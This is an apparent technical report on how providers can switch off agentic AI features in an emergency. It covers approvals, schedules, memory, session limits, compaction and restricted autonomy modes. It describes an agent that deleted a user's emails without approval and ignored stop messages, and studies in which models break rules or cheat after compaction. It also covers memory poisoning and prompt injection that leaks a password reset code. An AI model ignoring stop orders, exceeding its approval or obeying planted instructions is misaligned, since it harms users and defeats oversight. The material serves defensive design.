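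The approver also has to be a person. On 30 October OpenAI added automatic review to its Agents API, in which a model approves or denies tool requests. This may work well in normal use, but if the provider is restoring approvals because of a fault in the model, the reviewing model could have the same fault. Saved approvals can cause a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can let members save an "Always allow" approval for a website. These approvals cannot override an administrator's block, but an operator who only restores the approval prompts should make sure that saved approvals no longer apply.

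An agent that is waiting for approval is the easiest to stop, because it is already at a safe point and the operator only has to deny the request. Changing an agent's rules mid-run is harder. In Claude Managed Agents, a developer can change a session's tools and approval rules only while the session is idle, so the developer must interrupt a running session, wait for it to become idle, make the change and let it continue.

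Even that fails if the agent has an open workflow run, a job that can continue alongside its main conversation. The interrupt does not end these jobs, and Anthropic's system rejects changes to the agent's tools until they end. Anthropic recommends either asking the agent in a message to stop the jobs or waiting for them to finish. In an emergency, though, a faulty model may ignore the message, and waiting lets the work continue.

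Spending limits may offer a way around this. A session that reaches its limit pauses, along with its workflow runs, and no message can restart it until someone raises or removes the limit. A developer can lower the limit to just above what the session has spent, which should pause it soon. However, Anthropic designed these limits to control costs, and the method works only for sessions that had a limit from the start.

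In OpenAI's Agents API, removing a tool from a saved agent affects only new sessions. Since 30 October, developers have been able to replace an existing session's tool list. Changes to developer-supplied tools take effect at the next model call, but changes to OpenAI's built-in tools may not take effect until the next turn. If a turn still has half an hour to run, cancelling it is safer than waiting for the new list to take effect.

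### Remote browsers and the user's own machine

How hard it is to stop computer use depends on who controls the computer. Some products give the agent a browser on the provider's servers. OpenAI added one to its Agents API on 29 September 2026. The provider can close such a browser at any time, even if the user's laptop is off. This stops the agent from taking further actions in the browser but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent has booked a flight, for example, the airline still has the booking, and the login may remain valid on the airline's side until someone logs out.

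Other products control the user's own machine. OpenAI's Codex desktop app can operate applications on macOS and Windows and use websites through a Chrome extension. The program on the user's machine (the client) has to receive the order to stop. If the laptop is offline or runs an old version of the client, the order may arrive late or have no effect, as with the phone apps in the previous section.

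The provider still has some control in that case, because the model usually runs on its servers. The client sends a screenshot and receives the next click, so if the server stops responding, the agent stops after its current action. This does not stop programs the agent has already started. If the Lisbon agent had written a small script that retries a hotel booking every minute, the script would keep running on the laptop without the model. The client therefore has to keep track of the programs it starts, so it can shut them down when it receives the order to stop or loses contact with the server.

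Stopping an agent is easier when it runs in an isolated environment, because closing the environment ends everything inside it. In local sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, according to *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. But *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security software vendor Harmonic Security, points out that Claude's computer use works outside that protection. Shutting down the virtual machine would end a script inside it but not necessarily Claude's clicks on the user's desktop.

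### Schedules, triggers and cancellation

Background tasks are designed to be hard to stop by accident. OpenAI lets developers run a model's response in the background, where it continues even if the connection drops, whereas breaking the connection cancels an ordinary response. To stop a background response, a program must send a cancel request with the response's identifier. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, this request works only for background responses, so an emergency program has to know which kind of response it is stopping. Sending the request twice does no harm, so the program can cancel every task on a list of recent background tasks without first checking which have finished.

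Closing the application doesn't necessarily stop agentic tasks. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, background sessions in Claude Code keep running without the terminal window where the user started them. In Claude Cowork, scheduled cloud tasks run even when the laptop is shut and no device is online.

Pausing a schedule does not necessarily stop the agent. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* states that a pause blocks later scheduled runs, but sessions already under way continue and people can still start the job by hand. OpenWork's *Create an active Automation from an app surface*, the manual for a much smaller product, likewise states that deactivating an automation does not cancel a run in progress. In both products, an operator who pauses the schedule still has to find and stop any current run.

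A trigger may also have fired without any visible result. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, puts each scheduled job in a queue before it runs the agent, according to Microsoft's *Automate agents with routines (preview)*. Anthropic staggers scheduled jobs by up to nine minutes so that they don't all start at once. A job due at 20:00 that hasn't started by 20:05 may still start. Checking the flag again at the start of each run catches both queued and delayed jobs.

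Anthropic does not run missed jobs after a pause. This prevents weeks of old tasks from starting all at once when the operator restores the function, but some tasks never happen. If the provider pauses schedules on 10 May and restores them on 12 May, nobody checks the user in for the Lisbon flight. To catch such cases early, the provider can list every task due in the next few days and write to those users first. Anthropic also has an archive command, which ends a schedule permanently. It is unsuitable for a temporary shutdown because customers would have to recreate their schedules, and one organisation can have up to 1,000.

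### Switches for administrators

Several companies also let administrators at their business customers turn these functions off, so a customer can act without waiting for the provider. The documentation is clear about how to turn a function off but often leaves out what happens to agents that are already running.

| Provider | Product and control | What it turns off | Runs already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
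| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise, browser and computer-use policies | Either function, for everyone or for a group | Not covered, except that "locked computer use" on macOS continues if a member had already enabled it |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT workspace agents, unpublish or delete | One shared agent | Not covered |
| Microsoft | Copilot Studio, computer-use setting | Computer use in one environment | Not covered |
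| Microsoft | Copilot Studio, hosted-browser setting | The remote browser for the whole organisation | Not covered |
| Anthropic | Claude Managed Agents, schedule pause | Later scheduled runs | They continue |
| Anthropic | Claude Managed Agents, interrupt | The current turn of a session | The turn stops, but open workflow runs do not end |

In an emergency, turning off computer use in ChatGPT Enterprise's workspace-wide baseline may not turn it off for everyone. The product applies policies from top to bottom, and an administrator can mark one so that the system ignores everything below it, including the baseline. If the sales team has such a policy, the change won't affect that team. A preview shows which rules apply to a particular person, and an administrator should check it for each group with its own policy.

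In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the computer-use setting applies to one environment, a separate area within a company's account, so a company has to change it in each environment. Microsoft also offers a command that changes the setting, which a script could run for every environment. Some customers have to use the command because the setting may not yet appear in their administration page.

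Claude Cowork is on by default for most organisations, but an owner can turn it off. The Claude extension for Chrome has its own switch, according to Anthropic's help pages. Some controls on local tools work only through the software a company uses to manage its employees' computers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Shutting everything down may therefore involve two administrators with different access.

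*Configure Claude for your organization*, a guide from the security company PromptArmor, lists a Cowork setting called "Allow 'Act without asking' mode" and a switch for Dispatch, a function for persistent agents that control the user's computer. Harmonic Security, which checked a Team account on 10 September 2026, reports finding no administrator switch for Dispatch in the documentation. The two guides may describe different versions of a product that changes every few weeks. An administrator can settle the question by starting a harmless 20-minute task, turning Dispatch off and watching whether the task continues.

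## What does it take to switch off persistent memory and long sessions?

Stopping an agent does not delete its saved notes. If a web page tricked the Lisbon agent into saving "always book through this agency", that note could influence a new session a month later, even in plain chat. A provider that disables memory therefore has to deal with stored data as well as running software. Long sessions raise a related problem. A conversation that has lasted for hours carries its own history, and the usual way of shortening that history can delete the user's instructions.

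### Reading, writing and keeping

A "memory off" button can control three operations, each of which can have its own flag. Reading puts stored notes into the context window of a new conversation, writing saves new notes, and retention decides whether existing notes stay in the store. Suppose the store holds a note that a user prefers aisle seats, and the user mentions in today's chat that he has become a vegetarian. Turning off reading keeps the seat note out of the chat's context window, turning off writing prevents a new note about his diet from being saved, and turning off retention removes the seat note from the store.

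| Reading | Writing | Existing notes | What the product does |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Kept | Suggests an aisle seat and saves the new diet |
| On | Off | Kept | Suggests an aisle seat but does not save the diet |
| Off | On | Kept | Asks about seats, but saves the diet for later use |
| Off | Off | Kept | Asks about seats and saves nothing. The old note returns when reading resumes |
| On | On | Deleted | Asks about seats and starts a new store with the diet |
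| Off | On | Deleted | Asks about seats, and later uses only notes saved since the deletion |
| On or off | Off | Deleted | Asks about seats and has nothing to bring back later |

If the provider turns off reading but leaves writing on, memory looks disabled to the user while the product keeps collecting notes. If the fault lets web pages plant notes, more of them accumulate during the shutdown. In most emergencies the provider should turn off both reading and writing but keep the store, because this stops the harm without destroying anything. Deleting the store makes sense if the product saved data it should never have had, but it also removes the evidence of what went wrong.

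Turning off memory reading does not remove notes from the context windows of conversations that are already open. The orchestrator can leave the notes out of later model calls, but earlier answers based on them remain in the conversation, so restarting it is safer.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes controls for several of these combinations. Turning Memory off keeps the user's past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns Memory back on. "Delete and turn off memory" also deletes the remembered information shown in the memory summary, but keeps the chats. A temporary chat can read existing memories if the user chooses that at the start, but it never writes new ones. Temporary chats previously did not use memory at all, according to OpenAI's 2024 *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

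When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. If a provider used this setting as its emergency switch, it would schedule every user's memories for deletion, and they would be gone by the end of a six-week incident. The provider could also lose track of who already had memory off, and turn it on for them when restoring memory. The emergency flag should therefore be separate from the user's setting, with memory active only when both are on.

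ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can set shared memory by role, according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*. A setting beneath it controls "improved memory", a summary that ChatGPT continually updates. Improved memory is off by default in healthcare and other regulated workspaces.

Before turning memory off, the provider should list the features that depend on it. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, an annual review of a person's chats, works only with both saved memories and chat history turned on.

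### Memory outside the memory store

Besides saved notes, the most visible form of memory, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete the memory, the original chat and any other copies. Projects can also have project-only memory, which lets chats refer to other conversations in the same project but to nothing outside it. A switch that covers only the account-wide store could leave project-only memory working.

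OpenAI has a separate setting for browser memories, which come from summaries of the web pages a user visits. Workspace agents also have their own memory, separate from browser memories. In ChatGPT, the agent has a separate memory for each user, while in Slack it has one for each channel. A bad note in a channel's memory could affect everyone who uses the agent there, but it would not carry over into ChatGPT.

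An agent can also leave notes for itself in ordinary files. If it has a folder that persists between runs, it can write a to-do list on Monday and read it on Tuesday, even with the memory tool switched off. The provider could give each run an empty folder, but this would break coding projects, where the agent has to keep working on the same files.

At least one memory store should probably stay on when the others are switched off. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide risk or violence. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* confirms that turning off memory does not disable this use of earlier context. That is sensible when the fault lies in personalisation, but the summaries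 still need their own switch because they can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 of OpenAI's own evaluations, they scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

### Planted memories and quarantine

Memory poisoning means getting an AI product to save planted text as a memory, so that the text influences later sessions. An ordinary prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends, but a poisoned memory can take effect weeks later. The attacker does not need the user's password. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how an agent can read corrupted input through a tool, such as a web search, and save it as part of its regular operation.

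Estimates of how often memory poisoning works vary. The reported success rates for an earlier attack were over 95% for planting a memory and over 70% for steering the agent on most datasets, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the tests largely used idealised or controlled settings. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that, without any defence, poisoned memories shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Memory sanitisation reduced this to 27% overall, but only to 37% for the hardest attacks. Checking records one at a time can miss attacks that split the planted content across several records that each look plausible.

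After an incident, the provider cannot just turn memory back on and rely on a filter. Deleting every memory may not be enough either. A product that rebuilds memories from past chats, as ChatGPT may do, could recreate the planted note if the chat containing the malicious page is still in the history.

Quarantine means keeping suspect notes in the store but blocking the product from reading them until someone has checked them. The provider needs to know when the product saved each note and where its content came from. Suppose a flaw in the browser tool let web pages plant notes from 3 to 9 June. A user has 40 notes, six of them saved that week, and two of those six came from web pages. Quarantine by source blocks two notes, while quarantine by date blocks all six. If the provider is not sure the browser tool was the only way to plant notes, it should block all six and leave the other 34 available.

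An agent can also save new notes based on a bad one. If it read a planted note on 12 June and saved a conclusion based on it, the new note would fall outside the suspect week and appear to come from the agent's own work. OpenAI's logs for workspace agents record when an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory. An investigator could use records like these to look for runs in which the agent read a suspect note and later saved another.

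A continually updated summary is harder to quarantine because it merges many chats into one text. The provider would have to restore a version from before 3 June or rebuild the summary without the suspect chats. ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans.

Switching off persistent memory would be easier if the product sorted memories as they arrived. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping untrusted "candidate" memories separate from trusted ones until the surrounding software promotes them, and limiting trusted memories to structured entries with little authority. The software could promote "Seat: aisle" but not a free-form instruction to use a certain travel agency. Users lose some flexibility, but in an emergency the provider could stop promoting new memories while the product kept reading the trusted ones.

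### Tokens, turns, time and tool calls

A provider can limit a session by tokens, user turns, elapsed time or tool calls, and the choice determines which sessions get cut short. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled histories of about 100,000 tokens from three kinds of use. The chat histories averaged 257 user turns, the tool-use histories 9, and the research histories one, because the agent worked alone after the first message. A limit of 50 user turns would end an average chat after about 20,000 tokens but never affect the research agent.

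| Limit on | Works best against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Faults that appear when the context is very full | Compaction can reset the count |
| User turns | Faults that build up in conversation | An agent can work for hours on one message |
| Elapsed time | Agents left running unattended | A fast agent can do a lot in ten minutes |
| Tool calls | Agents that act too many times | One call can start a program that runs all night |

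If the orchestrator counts only the tokens in the context window, each compaction lowers the count, and a session can continue indefinitely without reaching the token limit. The provider has to count all the tokens since the session began. Sub-agents create a similar problem because each has its own context window, so their tokens and tool calls should count towards the main session's limit.

An elapsed-time limit can also end a harmless session, such as one where the agent has been idle overnight, waiting for its user's approval. The clock should probably stop during such waits.

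### How compaction can remove a restriction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to go through her email. The agent ran on her own computer using OpenClaw, an open-source program. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was missing afterwards. The agent began deleting emails. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and sent two more stop messages by 6:03, but the agent carried on. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

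TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. The account rests on Yue's posts and screenshots, and the news site TechCrunch could not verify it independently, according to AIChief's *Meta AI researcher's inbox overrun by rogue agent*. The explanation that compaction was to blame also comes from Yue. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she may have missed something.

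Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox and nearly the same restriction, and ran 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the restriction. Repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

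*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in seven models. Each model received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in context, but after the context was compacted into a summary, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The summaries were deliberately very short, which probably raised the figure. Compaction increased violations of organisation-specific rules far more than violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing private data, which models often follow without being told.

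Studies differ on how many restrictions survive. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries kept only 17% on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of users' constraints. Part of the difference may come from the material. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long, often unrelated histories, whereas many of the real constraints described the software the user wanted. In the real sessions, compaction dropped only 6% of those feature requirements but 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. The losses were therefore concentrated among the restrictions that matter most for safety, which makes the 81% less reassuring.

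A provider that compacts sessions earlier to keep them short could make matters worse. On a programming test with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth nearly two. Models differed widely: Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. However, Wang and colleagues found that a single compaction keeps more constraints when the history is shorter, but they did not measure the combined effect over a whole session.

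A better solution is to keep restrictions out of the summary altogether. Chen copied the rules back into the context after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Compaction also did no damage when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many orchestrators leave untouched. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect constraints from the user's messages in a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of them. For a restriction like Yue's, the provider can go further and make the gateway refuse unapproved deletions.

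Switching off memory can also remove restrictions. TechBriefly reports that after the deletions, Yue's agent saved a new rule to its memory forbidding bulk email operations without explicit approval. If an operator then turned off memory reading, the agent would lose access to that rule along with the seat preferences. Users' restrictions therefore need a separate store that stays on when memory is off.

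### Evidence that long sessions are riskier

In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations (quoted in Ars Technica, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later.

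In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in its own tests of long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It did not give the rates before and after, so the remaining risk is unclear.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the largest decline in safe replies. Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for the harmful answer, and a classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. Across the models and requests, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The rate was 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st.

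Much of the decline came within six replies, so a 50-turn limit would not have prevented it, and a five-turn limit would make a chatbot nearly useless. The experiment also did not include equally long conversations with a harmless user, so it shows the effect of persistent pressure more than that of length. However, the replies kept getting worse even when the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful later on, which suggests that the accumulated history plays some part.

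Longer contexts can also make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of agents with very long contexts, Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of harmful requests at first but only about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Some models with context windows of a million tokens or more lost over half their performance at 100,000 tokens, on both harmful and harmless tasks.

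Other studies found that long sessions did little or no harm. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions after conversations of up to 21 turns. Longer conversations mostly had no effect or improved accuracy, but Qwen2.5 became less accurate and less likely to express uncertainty when the earlier turns were misleading. The study tested factual accuracy, so it is weak evidence about refusals. Salle and colleagues found that the timing of compaction barely affected the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The cheating in their runs also began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules during compaction cannot have started it.

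The choice of model may matter more than session length. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined conversations with users who showed delusions and growing distress, and found that the choice of model best predicted safety failures. Most of the controlled studies used small or older models, so their percentages should not be applied to current products. Some evidence about long autonomous runs comes from practice. OpenAI found unwanted behaviour in a long-running internal research model that its earlier tests had missed. A provider has good reason to shorten sessions when its own tests show that a model fails late in a session, but the published evidence does not support one limit for every model.

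### A fresh chat as the fallback

A user who reaches a new session limit may lose context that took hours to explain. A student would have to tell the chatbot again what the class has covered, and a programmer would have to repeat why the team rejected the first design. Turning off memory is less disruptive in any one chat, but it affects every chat. For example, the chatbot would no longer consider a user's diet when searching for restaurants unless the user mentioned it.

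A good fallback warns the user before the limit, leaves the old conversation readable and offers a summary that can start a fresh chat. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, provides a usable template. Its prompt asks for progress and key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any data needed to continue, and the software keeps the original task in full. For the Lisbon trip, the summary could read:

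> **Task:** Arrange my trip to the conference in Lisbon, 12 to 14 May.
> **Done:** Flight booked for £180.
> **Still to do:** Find a hotel. Check in online on 11 May.
> **My restrictions:** "Don't book anything without asking me."

The restrictions should be in the user's own words, because a paraphrase can weaken them. The user should be able to edit the text and save it as a file, so it stays available while memory is off. The product should not automatically save the text as a memory, because that would bring back the memory writes that were switched off.

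The summary can also carry the fault into the new chat. If a web page has planted an instruction, or the user has gradually talked the model into helping with something dangerous, a faithful summary may list it under "still to do". The software can reduce this risk by summarizing only the user's messages and the records of completed actions, not text from web pages. Having another model write the summary might help if the first one is faulty, but the provider should test the pair first. When Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before on a test of reproducing research papers, while GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

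When a user is in distress, starting a fresh chat can remove the warning signs along with the bad history. Someone who mentioned suicide an hour ago might ask a question in the new chat that looks harmless by itself. The provider should keep safety summaries active when the new chat starts, and the message that ends the old conversation should include both crisis contacts and the link to the new chat.

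## How can autonomy levels define what a restricted mode keeps?

An operator who can switch off booking, memory, schedules and long sessions separately still has to decide which of them to switch off together. Deciding during an incident takes time, and the agents keep working in the meantime. A provider can make most of these decisions in advance by preparing restricted modes, so that the operator only has to choose one. A restricted mode is a named, pre-tested set of flag values that keeps chat working and turns off a list of agentic functions.

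An autonomy level describes how far an agent may act without a person's direction or approval. A provider could base a restricted mode on these levels, moving the product down one or two when a fault occurs, but the published scales don't all measure the same thing.

### Three scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user.

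| Level | User's role | Division of work | Controls the product must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | The user invokes or approves every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Either can hand control to the other, and both see the progress |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback |
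| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval requests, with conditions the user can change |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At L2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis himself. At L4, the agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments, and it interrupts the user only for things like a password or to confirm the report's format. Developers can therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

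The same paper proposes autonomy certificates. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level. The certifier would then test the agent on tasks, first with no help from a user, then with approvals only, then with increasing user involvement until it reached a set score. An agent that reaches the score without help is L5, and one that needs only approvals is L4.

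Changing an agent's tools or environment can invalidate its certificate, because either change can affect when the agent involves its user. A restricted mode removes tools, so the normal product's certificate might not cover it. If certificates came into use, a provider would need to get one for each mode before an incident, since renewing a certificate means repeating the procedure.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the scale used for self-driving cars to measure how much an agent can do without outside direction or control. At A.0 the system can act only as the person in charge dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 it automates several while the person stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances,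 and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues use two scales they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. Capability levels C1 to C5 describe what an agent can do, and Allowed Autonomy Levels A1 to A5 describe what the organisation permits. An agent's autonomy level cannot exceed its capability level, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. Within that limit, reviewers choose the highest level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation should not deploy the system in that form.

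- **A1:** The agent does one bounded task each time a person calls it.
- **A2:** The agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3:** The agent carries out multi-step work under supervision. Each action needs approval, must be reversible, or must come with a way to limit the harm.
- **A4:** People set the goal and the limits but do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones.
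- **A5:** People set policies, and the agent makes the decisions.

ExxonMobil runs two systems one autonomy level below the highest they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4, but the company runs it at A3 because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act, but the company limits it to giving advice (A2). Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either system, so it is unclear how much harm the lower levels prevent. Their scheme would still help in an emergency, because the company can move the data system from A3 to A2 without reassessing its capability. The system would still find gaps and recommend repairs, but people would make the repairs.

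The same product can get different grades on the three scales. In the table below, the research agent's L3 is the grade Feng and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Research, and the chatbot's A.2 is the grade Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5. The other entries are based on the published definitions.

| Product | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
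| Plain chatbot | L1 | A.2 | A2 |
| Research agent that returns a report | L3 | A.3 | A2 |
| Travel agent that asks before paying | L4 | A.3 | A3 |
| Travel agent that buys non-refundable tickets without asking | L4, if it still asks when stuck | A.4 | A4 |

The research agent gets a fairly high grade for independence but only A2 for permission, because its report is still advice. The travel agent stays at L4 when it stops asking about payments, although its permitted level rises from A3 to A4. An instruction to "go down to level 2" could therefore mean several things, and "A.3" and "A3" look almost identical, so a provider should name its modes in words.

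### From a level to flag values

The Allowed Autonomy Levels are the easiest to turn into flags because they state conditions for individual actions. At A2, every function that changes something outside the conversation is off. At A3, a function can stay on if the user can undo its effects, and otherwise the assistant has to ask first. For the assistant that booked the Lisbon flight, these rules give the following values:

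```
                  A3           A2
edit_document     on           off
send_email        ask first    off
make_payment      ask first    off
open_web_page     on           on
read_inbox        on           on
```

The document editor stays on at A3 because it keeps earlier versions.

An assistant restricted to A2 can still leak secrets. It can read the inbox and open web pages, since neither changes anything. Suppose a page contains a planted instruction to open an address that ends with the password reset code from the user's latest email. When the assistant opens that address, whoever runs the website receives the code.

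An autonomy level describes the user's role and doesn't limit what the tools can reach. At A3, payments stay on as long as the user approves each one, so the user is closely involved, but one careless click could still cost £1,000. An agent that works alone all night in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a project with no network connection, can at worst ruin the copy and waste computing time.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. They also point out that an L4 agent that needs only a user's simple approval to earn money on its own is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs no approval.

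Anthropic found a similar separation in how customers use its models. It had Claude score tool calls from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy, then averaged the scores for similar actions. Sending meeting reminders automatically scored 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for the people who requested them scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated.

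### A second axis for permitted actions

A restricted mode therefore needs to set both how closely a person is involved in each function and what the function is permitted to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of "efficacy", which runs from E.0 to E.5, could serve as the second setting. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. They grade both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 for autonomy. But they grade Claude at E.3 for efficacy and AlphaGo at only E.1, because AlphaGo can't affect anything beyond the game.

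However, the efficacy scale is too coarse for setting flags. It distinguishes simulated environments, environments where people carry out the agent's suggestions, and physical environments. Sending an email, paying a bill and deleting an online folder don't fit neatly into any of these. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in every environment, so the scale doesn't account for the leaked reset code.

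The everyday consequences of an action make a better second axis. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises permissions around spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information, in a study of people without a software background. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. It then blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person, in that order. In a restricted mode, flags can block the dangerous actions, and approval prompts can handle the ones sent to a person.

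### A table for two restricted modes

The table below sets both axes for a fictional assistant, with invented limits. Supervised mode is for faults in how the agent chooses its actions, such as buying things nobody asked for. Advice mode is for faults that let outsiders control the agent, or that the provider does not yet understand.

| Function | Normal operation | Supervised mode | Advice mode |
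|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | On | On | On |
| Web search | Live pages | Live pages, reading only | Saved copies of pages |
| Code execution | On, with network | On, no network | On, no network |
| File access | Read, edit and delete | Read, and edit where the user can restore an earlier version | Files uploaded to the current chat |
| Email | Read and send | Read and draft, with approval for each message sent | Off |
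| Payments | Up to £500 each | Off, with a link to the checkout page | Off |
| Computer use | On | Off | Off |
| Memory | Read and write | Read only | Off, but the store stays intact |
| Schedules | Start agent runs | Send reminders only | Send reminders only |
| Session length | 8 hours of agent work | 30 minutes and 5 approval requests per task | 10 tool calls per message, with no new limit on chat |

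The gateway described earlier can enforce most of these rows. Two fixed modes are also much easier to test than every combination of ten switches.

The nearest published equivalent is Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it turns off agent mode and deep research (long, multi-step web research) and limits several other functions. It guards only against attackers using prompt injection to extract data, and OpenAI did not design it for incidents. A user can turn it off for a single chat, which an emergency mode should not allow.

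### The hard rows

**Web search.** Opening a live page can send data out, as the reset code example shows. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that in Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only saved copies, so no live request leaves the company's network. Advice mode also reads only saved copies. Results may therefore be old or missing, so the assistant should give the date of each copy and not quote a saved fare as today's price. Saved pages can still contain planted instructions, which could make an answer wrong even if they can't send any data out. Supervised mode keeps live pages because the fault it addresses doesn't involve outsiders, and a travel assistant without current prices would be of little use. "Reading only" means that the assistant can't log in or submit forms.

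**Code execution.** Code with network access can send email even when the email tool is disabled, so leaving this function unchanged would undo the restrictions in several other rows. Turning it off completely would take away useful work that carries little risk. Without a network, the assistant can still add up a spreadsheet, draw a chart or check a calculation. OpenAI makes a similar compromise in Lockdown Mode, where users can't let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, access the network. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, but it can still work on files the user uploads. The code should also run on copies of the files, since a program can delete the originals without a network.

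Cutting off the network causes problems for developers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. A project that downloads a library each time it runs would fail in either mode. The provider could supply common libraries in advance.

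A switch for the chat product may also not cover code that runs elsewhere. Lockdown Mode, for example, does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A provider with several products needs a column for each one, or at least a list of the products a mode does not cover.

**Computer use.** Supervised mode should keep computer use off until the provider can limit the browser to particular sites and block it from submitting forms. A signed-in browser can usually send email, spend money and delete files, so turning computer use on would override the settings in those three rows, even while the user watches.

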